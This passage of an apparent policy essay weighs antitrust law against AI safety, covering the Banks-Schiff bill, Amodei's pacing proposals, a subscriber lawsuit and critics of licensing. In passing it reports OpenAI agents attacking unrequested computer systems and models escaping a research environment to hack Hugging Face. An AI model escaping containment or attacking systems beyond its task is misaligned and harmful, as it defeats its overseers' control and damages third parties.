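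In court, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for that purpose. The attorney general could ask a judge to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to increase the risks overall.

In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks's office presented the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and did not mention joint delays. The office also said that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts, but in the bill's text that prohibition covers only the exchange of information and help. If one company agreed to delay a model for biologists and another agreed to delay a model for programmers, each would have a market to itself, and a customer who objected would have to rely on the exclusive-purpose rule.

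That rule may be hard to apply. Suppose each of four developers plans to spend $3 billion on a new model, mainly to stop its customers from leaving for a rival. If all four agree to put off the spending for six months, none loses customers, and at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year each saves about $150 million. The delay might also give safety researchers time they badly need. A judge would have to decide whether the saving was a purpose of the agreement or only a side effect.

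The bill's supporters reply that fear of antitrust suits is already preventing useful work. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors, cites testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The companies have an interest in saying this, but it is fairly specific evidence for protecting exchanges of information, though it does less to justify joint delays.

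Just Security makes a different argument about delays. If several companies have similar models and one limits its release to trusted users, a Chinese developer can distil a competitor's model instead. A company might also want to give the government more than 30 days to examine a new model, but fear losing customers to rivals that gave only 30. In both cases, a company acting alone would put itself at a disadvantage and achieve little.

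The bill's endorsers include Google and the Future of Life Institute, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. The Institute also published the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, so its endorsement suggests that at least one prominent supporter of both aims will accept less competition for the sake of safety, even under fairly light supervision.

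### Amodei's request and the replies

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and on 12 September he argued that it was time to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

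Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination in the second step was legally difficult and would need government support.

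He wanted the government to mediate the companies' talks or at least make them possible. He wrote that it would not need to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such a waiver would remove a legal restraint without adding an official to the talks. The evaluators in the first step could check whether companies kept their promises, but they would have no public authority to decide whether those promises were good.

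Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of a federal framework with the same safety requirements for everyone. But he wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" before starting work on giving the public confidence. The two positions are partly compatible. A company can admit evaluators or publish its safety tests without its rivals' agreement, but a shared limit on how fast companies develop AI requires an agreement or a law.

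Others doubted that the industry should make these decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the companies should be allowed to regulate themselves. He pointed out that Anthropic wanted to slow the race while it was winning.

The White House did not grant a waiver. On 29 September, six companies signed the voluntary safety pact Trump had asked for. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

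### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying US subscribers. According to their complaint, the companies made an illegal agreement, mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals within hours. The plaintiffs say slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

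The plaintiffs' main difficulty will probably be proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must include facts suggesting that rivals agreed to behave alike, and that parallel behavior alone is not enough. Four executives praising a plan in public is weak evidence of a commitment, especially since the plan treated limits on speed as still to be arranged. The law also lets companies ask the government for rules that would reduce competition, and the plaintiffs do not object to the companies lobbying for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.

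The plaintiffs' legal claim is about competition, because it concerns what subscribers get for their money. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also made a complaint about accountability when he warned that AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" controlled its safety. A public body that approved and supervised a slowdown would answer Rowley's objection but not the subscribers', because they would still get slower progress than competition would have given them.

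### How much supervision the law demands

American courts already have rules for when supervision may replace competition. Under the state-action doctrine, a US state can replace competition with regulation, and companies that follow its scheme are safe from antitrust suits. The Supreme Court held in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980) that the state must have clearly expressed a policy of limiting competition and must actively supervise what the companies do.

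In that case, California made wine producers file price schedules and punished wholesalers who sold for less. The state's policy was clear, but its officials enforced the producers' prices without ever examining whether they were reasonable. The Court called this a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price-fixing and refused to protect it.

Later cases made the second condition stricter. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), insurers had jointly set rates that took effect unless state officials objected within a fixed time. Officials had checked some filings only for arithmetic and others not at all. The Court held that officials must have actually examined the rates, not just had the power to object to them.

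*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned a regulator controlled by the profession it regulated. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people without dental licences to stop whitening teeth. The Court held that such a board needs supervision too. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not compete in the same market.

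These rules are close to a legal version of premise 2, the claim that power is acceptable in few hands if it is properly accountable. Companies may restrain competition only when an elected government has chosen that policy and an independent official has judged the particular restraint. California's legislature had openly approved the wine scheme, but the Court rejected it because the state did not really oversee it.

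The doctrine protects schemes run by states. Congress can exempt any conduct from antitrust law, so the Banks-Schiff bill does not have to meet this standard. But informal approval by federal officials gives no protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that officials had known and tacitly approved, and the Court held that this was no defence. On that reasoning, White House encouragement through the September pact would not make a joint slowdown legal.

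The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the nearest federal equivalent. It lets companies make voluntary agreements when the president finds a possible direct threat to national defence or preparedness. A federal official chairs the meetings where companies draw up an agreement, and other interested people can usually attend. The attorney general must then find in writing that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Those companies were trying to get more supplies to hospitals, so it is uncertain whether the Act could also cover an agreement to produce less.

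| | State-action doctrine | Defense Production Act | Banks-Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must an official approve the agreement? | Yes, a state official must actually review the restraint | Yes, in writing | No, companies only give notice |
| Must officials consider a less restrictive plan? | Only if state policy requires it | Yes | No |
| Can the public see the agreement? | Depends on state law | Yes, with some exceptions | No, the notices are secret |
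| When does protection end? | Depends on state law | After five years unless renewed | No set date |

By this standard, the Banks-Schiff bill requires too little supervision to replace the competition it would remove. As in *Ticor*, officials could object but would not have to examine anything, and the companies would not have to wait for a reply. If the companies proved a genuine safety purpose, the attorney general could stop the agreement only by showing that it would probably increase the risks. An agreement that greatly harmed customers for a tiny gain in safety could therefore survive.

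The bill also weakened one check from an earlier draft. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would have sent the notices to the Federal Trade Commission as well as the attorney general. The bill's rule on proof is stronger than its rule on notice because the rule on proof makes the companies justify themselves in court. But a court would hear the evidence only if somebody sued, and outsiders would find it harder to sue over an agreement with secret terms.

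### The case against an exemption

On 7 October, two members of the Open Markets Institute called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) instead offered a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". They appear to accept that the companies should talk about safety but to reject the claim that this requires an exemption. Their position is a problem for the reconciling argument because they want public leadership and still oppose giving up antitrust law to get safety talks.

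Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, also opposed a formal exemption for agreements to slow down for safety, but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One recalled a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts, so readers cannot tell whether any of them advise AI companies.

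The experts disagreed about whether current law is adequate. Some thought the rule of reason could already separate genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Another replied that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably prevents judges from weighing safety against competition, and that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to do it. The same expert feared that if safety could justify a restraint, agencies would soon be asked to weigh other social goals. A third thought Justice Department advice on specific plans would suit the problem well, but wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better".

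Guidance tells companies what federal enforcers intend to do, but it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued. According to Just Security, federal agencies announced in 2014 that antitrust law should not obstruct the sharing of information about cyberattacks, but companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption in 2015. Advice on a single plan also often takes months, which is too slow for a newly discovered danger.

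Guidance is therefore probably enough for exchanges of safety information that are already lawful. A binding slowdown would need either a well-supervised exemption for an agreement between companies or a law that sets the limit directly.

### Conditions for a waiver that could serve both aims

The rules on supervision suggest what an acceptable waiver would need, although applying them to AI is an inference. Congress would have to name the dangers and limit the waiver to agreements about them, excluding any agreement on prices, wages or customers. An official would have to approve each agreement after considering whether a shorter or narrower one would be enough. Antitrust lawyers cannot judge this question alone, so the federal testing body, or another public body with technical skill, would have to examine the danger independently.

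The main objection to prior approval is that it would take too long. Congress could address this by letting companies pause work together as soon as they give notice, but requiring approval for any pause longer than, say, 14 days. A developer that found its model helping users make a biological weapon could then warn its rivals and pause with them the same day, but the companies could not use the emergency to withhold new products for a year.

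Approval should also end on a fixed date, perhaps after 90 days, unless the companies can show what safety work they have done in that time. This would make it harder to use a pause merely to postpone spending. The official could forbid the companies to raise prices in the meantime. Customers, smaller developers and people at risk from the models would need to be able to challenge the agreement in court. They would also need to see the agreement and the reasons for it, except for details that could help an attacker.

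Newcomers are harder to deal with. A pause that covered only the leaders would leave entry open, but followers who kept their pace would catch up if it lasted four months, about the lag that Epoch AI measured in May. The government would need a law to bind the followers too, because companies cannot sign a contract on behalf of competitors who refuse to join. The fairest law would apply the same test of danger to every developer and let any company below the limit continue.

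In November, Amodei (2026) moved towards legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law that would include embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Felstead considers the cleanest solution to be a legal duty to stop at a set level of danger, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. Developers could still compete on price, quality and safety below that level. But officials would have to recognise when a company had reached it, and the federal testing body does not yet have the money or staff to do so reliably.

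## The charge that the argument evades the inconsistency

A critic could accept all these conditions and still think the reconciling argument avoids the conflict between anti-monopoly and safety aims. The critic might object that it changes the subject, postpones the hard part, helps the leading companies, or assumes that somebody should decide who may build AI.

Hardly anyone has attacked the argument as a whole. Most of the critics below were writing about licences, audits or the regulation of large technology companies. The charge that the argument changes the subject is a reconstruction, since no critic seems to have published it in this form.

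### Changing the subject

A campaign under the slogan "No AI Monopolies" attracts people who want more companies. If its leaders later say that the number of companies never mattered as long as somebody supervises them, those people can fairly complain that they signed up for something else. They would be objecting to the leaders' lack of candour, and the objection could be justified even if supervision worked perfectly.

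The AI Now Institute came closest to making this charge in 2023, when it criticised the growing enthusiasm for auditing algorithms. It argued that audits, impact assessments and access to company data were "displacing structural approaches", partly because companies can treat such procedures as a cost of doing business. It also quoted the researchers Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who feared that people would stop asking a more basic question: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?" One could ask the same about a developer that passes every inspection. But the procedures the Institute criticised had vague standards and were often run by the industry. They are much weaker than an agency with the power to stop a project.

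A supporter can reply that reformers who hated monopolies have often chosen to regulate them, as Roosevelt wanted to in 1912. Narechania and Sitaraman count utility law and public options as anti-monopoly tools. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* recommends applying such tools to AI, though it concedes that this "may not map neatly onto the rhetoric of regulation versus deregulation". Someone who calls a supervised oligopoly an anti-monopoly policy is therefore using an old meaning of the term.

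This defence is good for scholars but weaker for campaigners, because few people who read that monopolies "must be avoided" will think of utility law. The charge of evasion is fair against a campaign until it announces that it would accept three or four developers under strict public control, and sees which of its supporters leave.

### Concentration now, accountability later

A law can limit entry from the day it takes effect, but a competent inspectorate takes years to build, so the public could end up with a concentrated market without ever getting accountability.

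The novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow made this argument about Google, Amazon and Facebook. In *Big Tech*, Doctorow (2018) predicted that ten years of strict regulation would leave these companies far richer and without any challengers. He expected that a company too big to fail would also become too big to regulate. In a later book, excerpted in Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' *Cory Doctorow’s New Book Explains ‘How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism’*, he added that giving large platforms public duties makes it harder to break them up. This is awkward for the reconciling argument, which relies on such duties.

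Suppose Congress limits entry now and has a 20 per cent chance each year of setting up proper oversight. The chance of still having no such oversight after five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If the protected companies spend their growing profits on lobbying, and the yearly chance falls from 20 per cent in the first year to 15, 10, 5 and 5 per cent in the next four, that figure rises to about 55 per cent.

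The industry's record gives some support to this worry. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential". According to the AI Now Institute, fifteen months later the company was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic documentation and review requirements on the largest developers. Anthropic first opposed the bill and then gave it hedged support. The governor vetoed it, but California passed a milder law a year later. In September 2026 Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, called for a structure that "doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job".

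The federal government has also exercised control over AI companies before setting formal rules. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation began asking for a formal framework after the government restricted Anthropic's models and managed the launch of one of OpenAI's.

A supporter can answer by reversing the order, so that no limit on entry takes effect until oversight is already working. None of these critics proposes such a condition, but a statute could require an auditor outside the executive branch, such as Congress's Government Accountability Office, to certify each year that:

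1. the testing body had enough staff and computing power to examine every frontier model before release;
2. it did examine them, against a published standard, and published its findings;
3. it could stop a model without the developer's consent, and a court could review its orders within days;
4. people outside the companies could bring complaints and receive reasoned answers.

The law would also have to specify what happens when the auditor refuses to certify, because this determines whether the leading companies want the inspectors to succeed.

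| Rule when oversight fails | Effect on the leading developers | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|
| The limit on entry stays | They keep their protection and lose their inspectors | A few companies hold unsupervised power |
| The limit ends and anyone may build | They face new rivals | More developers train models with poor supervision |
| All frontier training stops until oversight returns | They cannot improve their products | No new danger from these companies, but no new benefits either |

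Under the first rule, the companies would benefit from underfunding the inspectorate. The third rule gives them the strongest reason to support the inspectorate, but a president could then halt all domestic frontier AI development by withholding its budget, while foreign developers carried on. The second rule would probably fit the Declaration best. According to the Future of Life Institute, one of the Declaration's principles is that AI development must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future", and a limit that expires automatically is easier to reverse.

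The condition answers much of the charge but not all of it. A later Congress could repeal the condition and keep the limit. The federal testing body could not meet even the first requirement on $10 million a year, so no limit on entry could start today. Someone who expects a catastrophe within two years would therefore still face the original conflict, because they would have to tolerate unrestricted entry in the meantime or accept concentration before accountability.

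### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. After Amodei defended his proposals on X in August, Sacks replied that any agency set up to carry them out would be a "DMV for AI" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). The DMV (Department of Motor Vehicles) licenses drivers in many American states. Sacks predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would gain an advantage. He says Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks's own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

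Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, makes the charge in more detail in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He divides Amodei's programme into restrictions on open models, compulsory compliance frameworks, and export controls on chips. He argues that only rich companies could pay for independent tests, that a ten-person start-up could not staff a compliance department, and that customers would end up buying from a company like Anthropic. He compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug reaches the market.

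Miller is right about compliance, since fixed costs weigh more on small companies. He is only partly right about open models. In a July post for Anthropic, Amodei denied wanting to ban open weights and asked for the same safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. But the same test can have unequal effects. A closed developer whose model fails can add a filter and try again, whereas anyone who downloads an open model can remove the filter. The third pillar, chip controls, hardly fits the charge. Miller complains that the controls pushed China to build a competing chip industry, which does not protect Anthropic.

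Some on the left are also suspicious of Amodei. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* describes him as wanting what every chief executive wants, "to write his own rules".

One reply is that a rule can be good even if its author profits from it. Opponents of restrictions have commercial interests too. Dozens of companies, among them Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open-weight models, signed a letter against federal restrictions on such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Closed developers stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models, as Axios noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Disqualifying everyone who stands to profit would exclude almost everyone in the industry, on both sides. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in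 *The men building AI want us to fear it*, grant that AI's leaders may have selfish reasons for wanting a slowdown, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

Kahn adds that regulated industries can stay competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, although large chains probably find it easier to comply. His comparison shows that safety rules need not produce a monopoly, but it is less useful for predicting their effect in an industry where one training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

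Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, mainly by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training cost. In the August post, which The Code has archived, he wrote that the right rules could address AI's dangers, "institutionally constrain the power" of frontier companies, and leave room for open weights. His position is close to the reconciling argument, except that he treats concentration as a result of the cost of computing power rather than a goal.

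Exemptions may not address small companies' main problems. Pravin Kaushal, an Indian entrepreneur writing in The Wire in 2026, accepts that Anthropic's proposals spare smaller firms, but says the main obstacles for a start-up in Bengaluru have always been access and price, not compliance. He also expects rules written for frontier AI to become purchasing standards elsewhere, so that regulators in Washington and Sacramento would influence what a hospital in Kochi may buy. Kaushal does not suspect bad faith, but he thinks we should judge a regulation by who ends up bearing the burden, whatever its intent.

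His test can identify a rule that benefits its author while seeming to hurt it. Suppose a leading developer earns $10 billion a year and a safety rule costs it $200 million. If the rule also delays by a year a rival that would have forced it to cut prices by 5 per cent, the leader avoids losing $500 million and comes out $300 million ahead. An exemption based on revenue might not prevent this, because it would expire at about the point where the rival grew large enough to be a threat.

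The charge is therefore weak as a claim about motives but stronger as a claim about effects. It gives a legislature good reason to work out who would gain from each rule, but no reason to reject safety testing in general.

### The power to decide who may build

Doctorow also objected to regulation that leaves the tech giants in charge. In *Don't just fine Big Tech for abuses* (2018), he called it a constitutional monarchy, in which regulators place "modest limits on the power of the eternal monarchs". On this view, supervision improves the companies' behavior but doesn't justify their power.

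Konwinski applies a similar thought to AI, warning of a "permissioned frontier" where scientists and entrepreneurs need the consent of a few companies. He sees the internet as proof that this is avoidable. Telecommunications and computing companies had every incentive to close it, but Vint Cerf's protocols and Tim Berners-Lee's web let anyone build without asking permission. A supporter of the reconciling argument would agree with Konwinski that "good intentions are not a governance system", since Konwinski is criticizing private companies that answer to nobody.

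Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objected to giving the same power to a public body. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and raised the possibility of licensing their development. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will do no harm, just as nobody can make a pen that cannot write a threat. A regulator that insisted on safety would therefore have to keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service. People with the full model would then have far more power than everyone else, and anyone who wanted that power would try to steal the model, train another, or get a job at the company or agency that controlled it. He added that the licensing board would be undemocratic and "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

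Howard preferred to regulate uses, such as medicine or connections to sensitive infrastructure. He reasoned that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That reasoning has held up poorly since July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kaushal, they took more than 17,000 actions over several days. A rule about finished products would not have covered these actions.

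The same incident also supports Howard's case for open models, because Hugging Face used one to defend itself. Kaushal points out that Anthropic's best public model passed much security work to a weaker model because its filter could not reliably distinguish defenders from attackers.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, extends the objection to governments and to AI itself. "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence," he writes in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026). He thinks real threats have often led people to give up too much freedom, and cites the Soviet spies of the McCarthy period and the terrorists the National Security Agency faced when Edward Snowden worked there. He also doubts that centralised means can produce a decentralised future, and compares such attempts to bloody revolutions that end in authoritarian rule.

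The best reply is that some capabilities may need a gatekeeper. Amodei worries, for example, that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using easily obtained materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. He says tests should settle whether he is right. If he is, somebody has to decide whether a model's weights should be released, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

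But a gatekeeper can judge models without choosing companies. Sacks's DMV comparison supports this point, though he did not intend it to, because a DMV gives a licence to everyone who passes the test, however many drivers the state already has. New York City, by contrast, limited the number of taxi permits, and at the peak a single permit sold for more than $1 million. A safety test for frontier models could resemble either system.

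Konwinski, Howard and Barak therefore have a much stronger case against a fixed number of developers than against a test that anyone may take. The testers would still have great power, and people would need protection from them, but the testers would not be awarding a privilege to a chosen few. This defence means, however, that the reconciling argument cannot justify a cap on the number of developers by accountability alone. If twelve companies pass the test, a government that wants only four has to turn away eight that have done nothing wrong. A temporary shortage of inspectors might justify that.

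### Three other answers

Suppose a new company has $3 billion and wants to train a frontier model, while tests suggest that such models may soon help someone make a dangerous virus. One government might admit that safety and competition conflict and decide which matters more. Another might stop the company from training the model but guarantee it fair access to existing ones, so it could still compete in products. A third might let the company train the model, but spend heavily on protecting society from such viruses.

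Ranking the aims has the advantage of candour. Barak does something like this when he says that people and legislators can choose how to trade off efficiency, safety and individual autonomy. A simple version compares the yearly benefit of another developer, B, with the yearly probability p that it causes a disaster costing D. The government lets the company in if

B > p × D

If the new competition would save customers $10 billion a year and the disaster would cost $5 trillion, the break-even probability is 0.2 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent would admit the company and someone who puts it at 0.4 per cent would refuse, but they would at least know that they disagreed about the risk. However, nobody can measure p nearly this precisely, and the formula leaves out the value of freedom from domination. A movement that ranked its aims would also have to stop promising everyone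 what they want, and it could lose either its entrepreneurs or its safety campaigners.

Competition in products is a narrower aim. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, observe that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominate foundation models and also sell applications that compete with their own customers. Application developers paid more than $37 billion for access to models in 2025, triple the 2024 total. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a popular coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. One of Anthropic's co-founders said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company joining a rival. Since his reason was commercial, not safety-related, a regulator could have forbidden the cut-off without making anyone less safe.

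Ramzanali and Wheeler want neutrality rules that stop model providers from discriminating in price, speed or quality, cutting off customers for competing with them, or using customers' data to copy their products. They take the three dominant providers as given and do not say that safety requires so few. Using their rules to make it acceptable for only a few companies to train frontier models extends their proposal. It would mean giving up competition among those companies and the hope that an outsider could overtake them. Everyone would also remain exposed to a fault in one of three models.

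Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on what happens after a model is available. Because they expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, they want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. The idea goes back to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

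In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they distrust attempts to keep AI in a few hands. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, and AI has no equally scarce ingredient. If controls on AI delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, a government that wants a longer delay will have to restrict open weights, then access to companies' own models, and perhaps research. Even then, a cheaper way of training models could make the restrictions ineffective.

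They propose many smaller measures instead. Governments could pay people to find software flaws, help schools and hospitals test their systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and track dangerous materials. They note that tools which find flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and that defenders came to rely on them. Others support this approach, including Jackson (2026), who argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country's gain from AI will depend on how much is left after losses from accidents and misuse.

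Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have been poor at building resilience. It requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. The public would have to accept that some attacks will succeed while the defences are being built.

The time needed to prepare defences varies greatly by danger. Suppose a new capability reaches open-weight models six months after the frontier. A hospital that can repair its software in two months has time to spare. If protection against an engineered virus takes three years, people are exposed for two and a half years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* therefore recommends both strengthening public-health plans and delaying broad access to capabilities that favour attackers. It warns that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

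Faster progress would leave less time for every defence. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that AI will probably begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and will then be able to do things that Narayanan and Kapoor assume it cannot. In November, Kapoor and colleagues said they take that possibility seriously and plan to measure progress towards it. If the AI Futures Project is right, a country that relied only on resilience would have given up its means of slowing frontier AI development just when it needed more time to prepare its defences.
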